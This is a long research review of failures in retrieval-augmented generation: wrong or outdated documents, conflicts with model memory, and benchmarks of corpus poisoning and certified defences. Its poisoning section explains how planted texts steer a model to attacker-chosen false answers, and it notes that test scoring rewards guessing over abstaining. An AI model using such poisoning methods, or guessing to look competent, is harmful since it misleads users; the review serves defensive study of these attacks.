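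Training may explain part of the tendency to answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, so training a model to do well on such tests rewards guessing. They state that their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores higher than abstaining. Related documents might even strengthen the incentive by offering plausible names or dates, which raise the chance of a lucky guess.

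As a remedy, they propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The argument identifies an incentive to guess but doesn't measure how many errors it causes. It also doesn't imply that models must guess, since the model in *In RAG We Trust?* abstained every time its instructions required it to.

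Operators who can't retrain a model can add a separate check. Joren and colleagues combined the model's own confidence with an automatic judgement of whether the context was sufficient, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those that remained by 2 to 10 per cent. They also trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

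### Error types by stage

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues sorted such failures into 16 types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their pipeline included a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks and passes only the best ones to the generator. On 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, an automatic judge marked 832 answers wrong. A program then assigned each error to a stage. The last two columns give the number of errors before and after the researchers improved the pipeline.

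| Stage | Types of error | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large; text separated from its context | A cut removed the words "online booking platform", so the system could not say which platform a travel firm had introduced. | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | Evidence missed; chunks barely relevant; keywords matched but not the meaning | The question was about two companies, but all the top chunks were about one of them. | 262 | 130 |
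| Reranking | Relevant chunks ranked too low; irrelevant chunks ranked too high | The retriever found a defendant's sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the prompt. | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | Failure to abstain; fabrication; reliance on parametric knowledge; incomplete answer; misreading; answer to a different question; wrong order of events; wrong number | Asked which company changed its board first, the model chose December over October. | 272 | 288 |

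The researchers made two simple changes. They split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator. Accuracy rose from 73.3 to 82.8 per cent, so in this case the stage labels led to a useful repair. Generation errors increased slightly, although the generator was unchanged, and fabrications rose from 34 to 53. Some questions that had failed for lack of evidence probably now failed because the model misused the evidence it received.

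The labels are uncertain. The researchers classified 377 of the errors by hand, and the program chose the same stage for only 57.8 per cent of them. The researchers attributed 43 per cent of these errors to retrieval and 25 per cent to generation, while the program attributed 34 per cent to retrieval and 32 per cent to generation. A team that relied on the program might therefore spend as much effort on the generator as on the retriever, although the human labels suggest starting with retrieval.

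A correct label shows where the evidence was lost or misused, but not whether the answer would have been right if that stage had worked, because the generator might have misread the evidence anyway. A team can test this by putting the right passage into the prompt and rerunning the failed questions. If the model then answers only half of them correctly, even perfect retrieval would probably fix no more than about half of the retrieval errors. The real gain could be smaller, since a retriever also returns irrelevant chunks.

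Repairing one stage of the pipeline can also change which settings work best in another. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares retrievers of different quality. With BM25, the weakest, accuracy kept rising up to five documents. With the stronger ColBERT it peaked at about three, and with the paper's own retriever at one or two. The paper's explanation is that a good retriever usually puts the answer in the first document, so further documents mostly add noise, whereas each extra document from a weak retriever is another chance to find the answer. A team that replaces BM25 with a better retriever but keeps sending five documents may therefore lose part of the improvement.

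## Experiments with faulty and outdated documents

A RAG system can also give a wrong answer when every stage works but the document is wrong. This can happen without an attacker. An employee may mistype a figure, two departments may publish different rules, or last year's edition may stay in the folder beside the new one. If the retriever returns such a document as relevant, whether the error reaches the user depends largely on how the model weighs the document against its parametric knowledge.

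### When memory and document disagree

A model that always follows the retrieved documents corrects its own mistakes but copies every mistake in the corpus. Relying only on memory avoids copying those mistakes but loses the benefit of retrieval. If the documents are right on 90 per cent of questions and the model's memory on 60 per cent, the model can reach 90 per cent accuracy by always following the documents. To do better, it has to detect some of the wrong documents without rejecting too many of the right ones.

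Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how well six models could choose between their own answer and a document's. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered from memory and then with a document that gave either the right answer or an altered one. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated patients, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30. It switched to 30 with the correct document and to 45 when an altered document gave that figure, but it kept to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. The model could reject an implausible dose, but it had no way to tell that 30 was right and 45 was wrong.

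The next table covers only the cases in which either the document or the model's memory was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed a wrong document although its memory was right (%) | Followed a right document when its memory was wrong (%) | Correct, both kinds of conflict weighted equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31.3 | 90.1 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet (2024) | 40.1 | 88.1 | 65.8 |
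| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 50.0 |

A model that always followed the document, or always ignored it, would score 50 in the last column. Llama 3 did no better. The answer key contains at least one mistake. An example in the paper gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour.

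The models followed a document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a method that ranks the probability of the model's own answer among other answers given without a document, ranks the probability of its answer with the document among other answers given with one, and keeps whichever ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's score from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. The reported averages imply that, when a document conflicted with its own answer, GPT-4o followed 21 per cent of the wrong documents, down from 61, but kept its own wrong answer against 17 per cent of the right documents, up from 4. If right documents outnumber wrong ones by more than about three to one in such conflicts, the method causes more errors than it prevents, so it would probably lower accuracy on a well-kept corpus.

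### Four kinds of fault

After the five models scored near-perfectly with clean documents, Yang and colleagues tested them with faulty ones. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote 12 faulty versions of each of the 14,042 clean articles, one for each combination of four kinds of fault and three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious).

| Fault | Change to the article | What it imitates |
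|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | Names a wrong option as the correct answer | An outdated or wrongly entered fact |
| Contradiction | Keeps the right answer and adds a statement that another option is correct | Sources that disagree |
| Numeric typo | Drops, adds or swaps a digit in the right answer but keeps its letter | A typing or scanning error |
| Relevance poisoning | Adds two or three sentences of uninformative filler | Clutter in a neglected corpus |

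One index held all 182,546 documents, and a filter determined which versions the retriever could return, so only the documents changed between conditions. Five models each answered 700 questions under 15 conditions (no documents, clean documents, all versions mixed and the 12 faults), for a total of 52,500 answers. The prompt did not warn the models that documents might be wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity for each fault.

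| Model | No documents | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Filler | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

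When the documents were factually corrupted, every model did worse than with no documents. Llama's score fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen answered at least 53 per cent of all questions correctly from memory but wrongly with the corrupted documents. Opus 4.6 scored only four points lower than it did without documents, so a model can resist most such errors even without a warning.

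The filler test shows that models can ignore clutter next to a clear answer, but not how well they perform when the evidence is missing. Average losses were at most 5 points, although Llama lost 9.5 points with the most off-topic filler. The paper's main text describes filler as replacing the article's content, but according to the appendix, the filler comes after the article and leaves the right answer in place. The scores fit the appendix, since Llama can answer fewer than half of the questions from memory and could hardly have reached 94 per cent with the answers missing.

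The scores for numeric typos are probably too favourable as well, because the program checks only the letter of the chosen option. If the article gives option B as 1,000 mg instead of 100 mg, the model still gets a point for answering B, even though a nurse reading the dose in a written answer would get the wrong number.

More severe faults were not always more harmful. For factual corruption, severity changed scores by at most four points. Contradictions lowered scores most at the moderate level. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7 per cent when the false statement was hedged, 41.1 at the moderate level and 56.1 when it was bold and unqualified. Three other models showed the same dip, though less clearly in some cases. Models may be more likely to reject bold contradictions, but no person checked the severity levels, so the dip could also come from how Haiku wrote the moderate versions.

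### Why knowledge and average scores can mislead

A model's accuracy without documents does not predict how well it resists faulty ones. Qwen scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 from memory but 45 points lower when the documents were factually corrupted. Opus's score from memory may be too low because of the way the program reads answers, but other pairs show the same pattern. Sonnet 4 scored almost ten points higher than DeepSeek R1 from memory, yet their scores under factual corruption were within two points. Five models are too few to show how knowledge and resistance are related in general, but enough to show that an operator has to test resistance separately.

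Scores on a mixed corpus do not show how models perform in the worst cases. When the retriever could return any version, about 79 per cent of the retrieved chunks were faulty, but all models except Sonnet 4 and Qwen still did better than without documents. One reason is that seven of the 13 versions of each article (the clean one, three with typos and three with filler) support only the right option, so a model that sees several versions can often go with the majority. Sonnet 4 and Qwen were less than one point apart on the mixed corpus, but 22 points apart when the only article on the question contained a factual error, as can happen in a real corpus, where many facts appear in just one document.

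The scores also show how bad a corpus would have to be before retrieval stopped helping on average. If a share f of questions meets an article with factual corruption and the rest meet a clean one, Qwen's accuracy in per cent is

100 − 70.1 · f

This falls below the 83.1 per cent that Qwen achieves without documents when f exceeds 24 per cent. The same calculation gives thresholds of 27 per cent for Sonnet 4, 46 for DeepSeek R1, 79 for Llama and 84 for Opus 4.6. Retrieval can therefore still raise average accuracy when the corpus contains many errors.

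Yang and colleagues intend the benchmark for comparing systems and types of fault, not for predicting failure rates. Like the test with clean documents, this one is limited by its multiple-choice questions and the articles built from them. Another limitation is that a single model wrote all the errors. That model belongs to the Claude family, as do two of the five tested models, so its style might have affected those two models' results differently from the others'.

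### Misleading posts from Reddit

A test with documents written by people found smaller losses. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, along with 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects. Eight models judged whether each claim was true or false. All eight did worse with the five most similar posts in the prompt than with none, even though the prompt warned that the text might be unrelated or incorrect. Accuracy fell from 74.5 to 68.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70.0 to 57.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1. For o4-mini the difference was less than one point, which could be chance.

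In one example, a model rejected a true claim about 2010 because of a post about the start of the COVID pandemic. The post was about a different period but wasn't necessarily false, so a filter that removes only false statements would not prevent this kind of error.

When the models received only posts labelled as misleading, accuracy fell to between 27 and 46 per cent. It was this low partly because the researchers labelled a post misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. The results with ordinary retrieval don't depend on these labels, but the corpus contained only Reddit posts, 72 per cent of which were unrelated to the truth of the claim. Many of PolitiFact's verdicts were probably also in the models' training data, which would favour answers from memory. The experiment shows that retrieval from a poor corpus can be worse than no retrieval, but it provides little evidence about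 retrieval from reliable sources.

Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 claims to four people. The two with little political knowledge became more accurate when they read the posts, and the two experts did well with or without them. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that people handle such material better than the models did.

### Old versions beside current ones

Documents that were accurate when written can become wrong later. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes a period from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the period, so a retriever that compares only embeddings can't tell which one is in force.

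In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search engine returns outdated documents. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and put the old and new versions of the articles into one search engine. When the search engine did not favour recent documents, its top five results included a current document for 87.1 per cent of questions and an outdated one for 88.4 per cent. Favouring recent documents reduced the share with an outdated document to 49.5 per cent, but also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2 per cent.

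The next experiment tested how one outdated passage affects the answer. Each prompt in the table below contained three passages, one of which gave the current answer. The table omits the remaining answers, which expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage (%) | Wrong, no outdated passage (%) | Correct, one outdated passage (%) | Wrong, one outdated passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
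| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0 | 4.3 | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 | 4.9 | 66.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 19.9 |

The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Even so, one old passage at least tripled the share of wrong answers. The old passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were very similar to the current ones. Outdated material on the web is more varied, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

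A system can avoid many of these errors by keeping track of which facts have been replaced. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a memory that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Peru, president, Balcázar". When a newer entry gives a different object for the same subject and relation, a fixed rule retires the old one. Ordinary RAG returned the replaced value 15 to 40 per cent of the time when it had to answer, and the rule reduced this to almost zero. These results come from a draft that tests one small model on the developers' own benchmarks. The rule would also retire a correct fact if the newer entry contained a typing error. *ChurnBench* (2026) points out that such a rule cannot update stored totals or cached results, because these are not separate facts that a new entry could replace.

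Deleting old documents creates a different problem, because some questions are about the past. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) reports that retrieval considerably improved answers about current events but worsened answers to historical questions. A software developer may also need a years-old manual that matches the version on a particular server. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) built a system that records the version of every document and searches only the one that the user names. It got all 20 questions about particular versions right, while ordinary RAG got 11.

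The benefit depended on the language model, which also had to extract the version numbers and interpret the questions. Across all 100 questions, accuracy rose from 58 to 90 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only from 47 to 55 per cent with Llama 3 8B. The test is small and the researchers wrote it themselves. Still, recording versions is sensible for any operator whose documents have them.

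### New topics and replaced components

The world also changes after a model is trained. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered only 8.8 per cent of questions about recent news correctly from memory, but 97.1 per cent when given the right article. Retrieval helps most on such topics, but the model also has little other information that would reveal an error in the article. Operators should therefore check documents about new subjects with particular care.

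A passage order that works well with one generator can work badly with another. Ouyang and colleagues put one current and one outdated passage in the prompt and varied their order. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.1 per cent of questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75.1 per cent when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 42.1 per cent correctly when the current passage came first and 70.0 per cent when it came last. A team that tuned the order for Llama and later switched to Qwen to save money would get 42 per cent accuracy instead of 70, even with the same documents and retriever.

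*Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) notes that a new embedding model can change the whole set of vectors even when the documents stay the same, because it assigns new numbers to every text. If the system embeds questions with the new model but keeps the old index, the question and document vectors are no longer comparable. Embedding the whole corpus again solves this but can take a lot of computation.

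Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, tested a small program that converts each new query embedding into the old format, which takes less computation than re-embedding the corpus. The program learns the conversion from a sample of texts embedded with both models. Searches with the converted queries found 95 to 99 per cent as many relevant items as they would have found after a complete re-embedding. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing the old index in this way only postpones re-embedding the corpus.

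Switching to a better retriever doesn't solve the problem of outdated text. Ouyang and colleagues compared two embedding models, and the one that found more of the current passages also found more of the outdated ones. An operator therefore has to test and recalibrate the whole system after such a switch too.

### Scoring sources for reliability

Several proposed remedies try to judge whether a document is reliable before the generator uses it. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, do this for single statements. A language model splits each document into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, and rates the credibility of each one from 0 to 10. For "Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics, in 1921", it should recognise that Einstein and the prize are real but that the connection is false. The system then combines this rating with the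 statement's similarity to the question:

reliability = α · similarity + (1 − α) · credibility

In the experiments, α was 0.4. The system selects the most reliable statements, links them step by step into chains of evidence, and gives the chains to the generator.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of questions that require several facts, using 1,000 questions from each. For each question, they added one document written by a language model to support a wrong answer. They measured accuracy with perfect credibility scores, which they set themselves, and with scores from a model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with Llama 3 8B as the generator. "Simple deletion" removes documents with low scores and leaves the rest of the pipeline almost unchanged.

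| Dataset | Ordinary RAG, no false document | Ordinary RAG, one false document | ReliableRAG, perfect scores | ReliableRAG, model's scores | Simple deletion, model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.9 | 19.3 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 38.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5 | 12.5 | 45.4 | 29.9 | 23.4 |
| MuSiQue | 18.9 | 3.3 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 15.3 |

With perfect scores, ReliableRAG did better than ordinary RAG did with no false document, so the chains of evidence seem to help on their own. But an operator who knew which documents were false could delete them. The results with a model's scores, which are 10 to 16 points lower, are a better guide to practice. On HotpotQA, the method recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the false document. It beat simple deletion by only 1.7 points there, although the advantage reached 9.4 points with other generators and datasets. A variant that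 gives the generator whole documents instead of single statements did best on HotpotQA with perfect scores, but it did worse than simple deletion with the model's scores.

Corrective RAG, an older remedy, rates how relevant the retrieved documents are and searches the web when the ratings are low. Zeng and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 on the political claims, using posts already linked to each claim. Accuracy fell from 50.6 per cent without documents to 37.2 per cent with Corrective RAG. The method searched the web in 70 per cent of cases, but general sources such as Wikipedia rarely settled the claims and often added more distracting text.

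A model that rates credibility without outside sources can rely only on what it learned in training. It can recognise a false statement about Einstein because thousands of texts describe his life. If its training ended before July 2026, it might give a low rating to the true statement that Keiko Fujimori is president of Peru, and the filter could then remove the fact that the operator had added to the corpus.

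## Tests with deliberately planted documents, and certified defences

Attackers can also plant false documents in a corpus, which researchers call corpus poisoning. Almost anyone can publish a web page or edit a public wiki, and an employee can add a file to a company's shared folder. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of 152 papers by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), explains that such an attacker needs no access to the model's weights. The attack works if the planted text ranks high enough for the retriever to return it and the model then bases its answer on that text.

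### What the attacker can do

A threat model sets out what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read the rest of it, query the model or change users' questions. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The attack succeeds if the system's response contains that answer.

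*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks that aim to make the system refuse certain questions, or refuse every question that contains a particular word, such as a company's name. The success rates below are for attacks that aim to produce false answers.

### The PoisonedRAG result

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and the retriever returned five passages. The table shows the results for PaLM 2, a Google model, on 100 questions from each dataset. The attacker had no access to the retriever.

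| Source of questions | Texts in the corpus (millions) | Correct without attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 | 70 | 97 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 | 80 | 99 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 8.8 | 83 | 91 |

With seven other models, including GPT-4, the success rate was between 88 and 98 per cent. A larger corpus gave little protection. When Zou and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million chunks, like that of the original RAG system, the attack still succeeded for at least 94 per cent of the questions. The retriever returns only the closest matches, so millions of texts on other subjects don't displace the planted ones.

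The result depends on the attacker knowing the question, but not its exact wording. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the success rate fell only to between 79 and 93 per cent. On 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts changed at most 0.4 per cent of the answers, so an operator who monitors average accuracy would probably miss the attack.

The main tests also used undefended systems whose prompts contained almost nothing but planted text. On Natural Questions, 96 per cent of the retrieved passages were planted. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return 50 passages, about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded for 41 per cent of the HotpotQA questions. Corrective RAG left the success rate between 74 and 78 per cent, because the planted texts were relevant and so passed its relevance check.

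### How correct documents weaken an attack

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62 per cent of their Natural Questions items, compared with 97 per cent in the original study. The original study used PaLM 2, which was no longer available, and Zhang and colleagues think the change of model probably explains the lower rate.

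They also added more texts with the correct answer to each corpus, first a medium number and then a large one. The next table compares PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG-AK, a later attack designed to make each planted text more effective.

| Source of questions | Attack | Success, original corpus (%) | Success, medium expansion (%) | Success, large expansion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 3 |
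| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG-AK | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG-AK | 99 | 47 | 12 |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81 | 30 | 8 |
| MS MARCO | CorruptRAG-AK | 96 | 66 | 44 |

In the original Natural Questions corpus, the retriever usually found only one text with the correct answer. After the expansion it found several, which displaced some of the planted texts and contradicted the rest. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, likewise argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages.

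The high success rates therefore depend on the corpus containing few correct texts about the question, whatever its total size. Well-known facts are harder to attack because they appear in many documents. A company rule, or a rare fact of the kind for which retrieval is most useful, may appear in only one.

The attacks were less effective in conversations with several turns, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue and then retrieved different texts. RAG-based agents remained highly vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues also compared ten language models from 2025 or earlier. All were vulnerable, though Claude resisted much better than the others.

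### How well defences work in tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows some of the results on the original Natural Questions corpus.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG success (%) | Correct under PoisonedRAG (%) | CorruptRAG-AK success (%) | Correct under CorruptRAG-AK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 27 | 88 | 4 |
| Perplexity filter | 60 | 27 | 89 | 4 |
| InstructRAG | 57 | 39 | 62 | 37 |
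| RobustRAG | 31 | 43 | 26 | 46 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 68 | 4 | 70 |

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. It hardly helped, because planted texts can be as fluent as genuine ones. InstructRAG changes how the system uses retrieved passages, and TrustRAG combines such changes with a filter.

TrustRAG's results look strong, but Zhang and colleagues judge that it gave only limited protection across their tests. About 95 per cent of the passages that the retriever returned under these two attacks were planted, so most of the correct answers probably came from what GPT-4o-mini had learned in training. That knowledge would be of little use for questions about a company's internal rules.

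Defences can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. In the benchmark's test of an attack called Phantom, the retriever never returned the planted texts. The undefended system answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for RobustRAG and 82 per cent for TrustRAG.

Research on defences is less developed than research on attacks. Mu and colleagues found that 28.4 per cent of the literature they reviewed dealt with poisoning attacks and 14.9 per cent with general defence frameworks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and called for more realistic targets and standardised evaluation.

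### RobustRAG and the voting certificate

A test shows only how a defence performs against the attacks the researchers tried. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, point out that stronger attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, have repeatedly overturned claims based on such tests. Their method, RobustRAG, has a proof that covers every possible planted text, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a limit.

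Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single planted passage can influence how the model reads the others. RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time and asks for an answer or "I don't know". With ten passages, the model produces ten answers, and one planted passage can change only one of them. The system then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, it can count votes. Suppose the retriever finds ten genuine articles about Peru's president. Six lead the model to answer "Fujimori", three older ones lead it to answer "Balcázar", and the lowest-ranked article gives no answer. An attacker who wants the answer "Balcázar" plants passages that push out the lowest-ranked articles. The ninth-ranked article is one of the six for Fujimori.

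| Planted passages | Genuine votes for Fujimori | Genuine votes for Balcázar | Most votes Balcázar can get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Fujimori |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Fujimori, certified |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | Possible tie, no certificate |

In general, if k′ of the k passages may be planted, the procedure counts the votes from the k − k′ highest-ranked genuine passages and certifies the winner if

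votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which is then too few to catch up. This holds regardless of what the planted passages contain or what the attacker knows about the system.

Open-ended answers are harder to count because "Fujimori" and "Keiko Fujimori is president" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the frequent ones and asks the model to answer the question from these keywords alone, without the passages. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least

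min(0.2 · n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten did, a keyword needed two mentions, so one planted passage could not introduce a new word by itself. If only five did, one mention was enough and the planted word would survive.

If a keyword has only one genuine mention, a planted passage can still supply the second mention it needs. The certification procedure therefore lists every set of keywords the attacker could produce, generates the answer for each set and records the worst answer. If there are too many sets to check, it counts the question as uncertified.

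### Accuracy and certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages, at most one of them planted. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with voting for multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
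| Current events, multiple choice (%) | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Current events, short answers (%) | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies (score) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

With RobustRAG, the answers to 69 of the 100 multiple-choice questions stay correct whatever one planted passage contains. Accuracy fell slightly on short factual questions, but it fell 7 points in one test with another model, Mistral 7B, and up to 15 points on biographies, where much of the detail can get lost when the system combines the answers. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question.

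The certified figure is a guaranteed minimum, and accuracy under a real attack can be much higher. When Xiang and colleagues planted a PoisonedRAG passage among the passages for the short-answer questions on current events, ordinary RAG with Llama answered 9 per cent correctly and RobustRAG answered 64 per cent correctly, although its certified figure was only 34 per cent.

Even that figure comes from only 100 questions, so it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way as an estimate for similar future questions. The certification procedure also needs the correct answer and the genuine passages, so an operator can use it in tests but can't certify answers in daily use. Conformal certificates do cover future questions, but they assume that the calibration data and future data are exchangeable. An attacker can break that assumption by planting documents after calibration.

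### Where the certificate does not apply

With five planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. No method that relies only on the passages could do better, since the useful genuine passages no longer outnumber the planted ones. PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question, and in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so the certificate didn't cover either test. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate. Xiang and colleagues consider a limit of one planted passage in ten realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to get many pages into the top results. That limit is less realistic for a shared folder where one employee can save ten files.

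Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. To find out which of two companies changed its board first, the model may need a passage about each, and when it reads them separately it can only reply "I don't know" or guess. Having the model read passages in groups helps, but ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, so one planted passage can corrupt a quarter of the answers. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they didn't test this.

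The vote also can't correct errors that nobody planted, such as those in the outdated and mistyped documents that Yang and colleagues imitated. If six of the ten articles about Peru had been old ones naming Balcázar, RobustRAG would have given the false answer "Balcázar", and a planted passage might not have been able to change it. The certified accuracy in the table excludes such cases because the researchers knew the correct answers.

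### Later certified methods

Later methods relax some of these limits by making other assumptions. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a document's rank or other signs of reliability to decide which passages to trust. This could help when a few reputable pages compete with many doubtful ones. Xiang and colleagues ignored rank and date because an attacker can manipulate both. The benefit of *ReliabilityRAG* therefore depends on how well the search engine resists manipulation.

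Xiang and colleagues also recommended removing planted passages before they reach the generator. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two defences for the retrieval stage and gives a sufficient condition for the first to be robust. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose internal representations in a separate encoder differ from those of the rest. It reports low attack success on three datasets, even against attackers who know how the pipeline works. Its guarantee requires most of the passages to be genuine, and the method assumes the attacker can't access the encoder.

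*PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted passages can shift the overall meaning of the combined text. This does not guarantee a correct answer, because changing a dose from 30 mg to 300 mg may barely change the measured meaning. The method also mainly targets false content, not prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions for the model. RobustRAG's certificate covers both because it holds whatever a planted passage contains.

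## Simulations and tests of repeated use

False statements in a RAG system's prompt can come from the system's own earlier output, as well as from attackers or faulty documents. One error can lead to another in a later turn of a conversation, in an agent's next search, or over months as the system's answers enter the corpus.

### Turns in a conversation

Suppose an employee asks an assistant how much parental leave she can take. The assistant finds last year's policy and answers 12 weeks, although the current policy gives 16. She then asks, "Can I split it?" That question alone is a poor search query, so many systems have a language model rewrite it using the conversation so far. The new query might be "Can employees split 12 weeks of parental leave?", which resembles last year's policy more than the current one. The retriever is therefore more likely to return the old policy again, and an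 answer based on it would seem to confirm the first.

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for multi-turn conversations. Trained annotators talked to a working RAG system about Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government pages and technical documentation, and corrected its passages and answers as they went. They produced 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 turns. The best retriever found 89 per cent of the relevant passages in its top five results for opening questions, but only 47 per cent for later questions, even after the questions were rewritten. The language models also answered opening questions better than later ones in almost all cases.

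Questions that make no sense on their own, such as "its address?", explain little of this drop. Among later questions, the retriever found 42 per cent of the relevant passages for questions of this kind and 48 per cent for those that stood alone. The annotators started each conversation from a prepared question and then deliberately varied what they asked, so the opening questions may have been easier. The benchmark also can't show how errors carry over from one turn to the next, because the annotators repaired the system's answers on 92 per cent of the turns and the models under test were always given the corrected history.

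*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to MTRAG that tests one turn from each of 666 conversations. About 46 per cent of its questions depend on earlier turns, compared with 18 per cent in the first version. The best retriever found 40 per cent of the relevant passages when it searched with the latest message alone and 49 per cent when that message was rewritten first. It did worst on banking and telecommunications pages, where different companies describe similar products in similar words. When a question was vague, the models tended to answer one plausible meaning instead of asking the user to clarify. In a real conversation, a wrong guess could also misdirect later searches.

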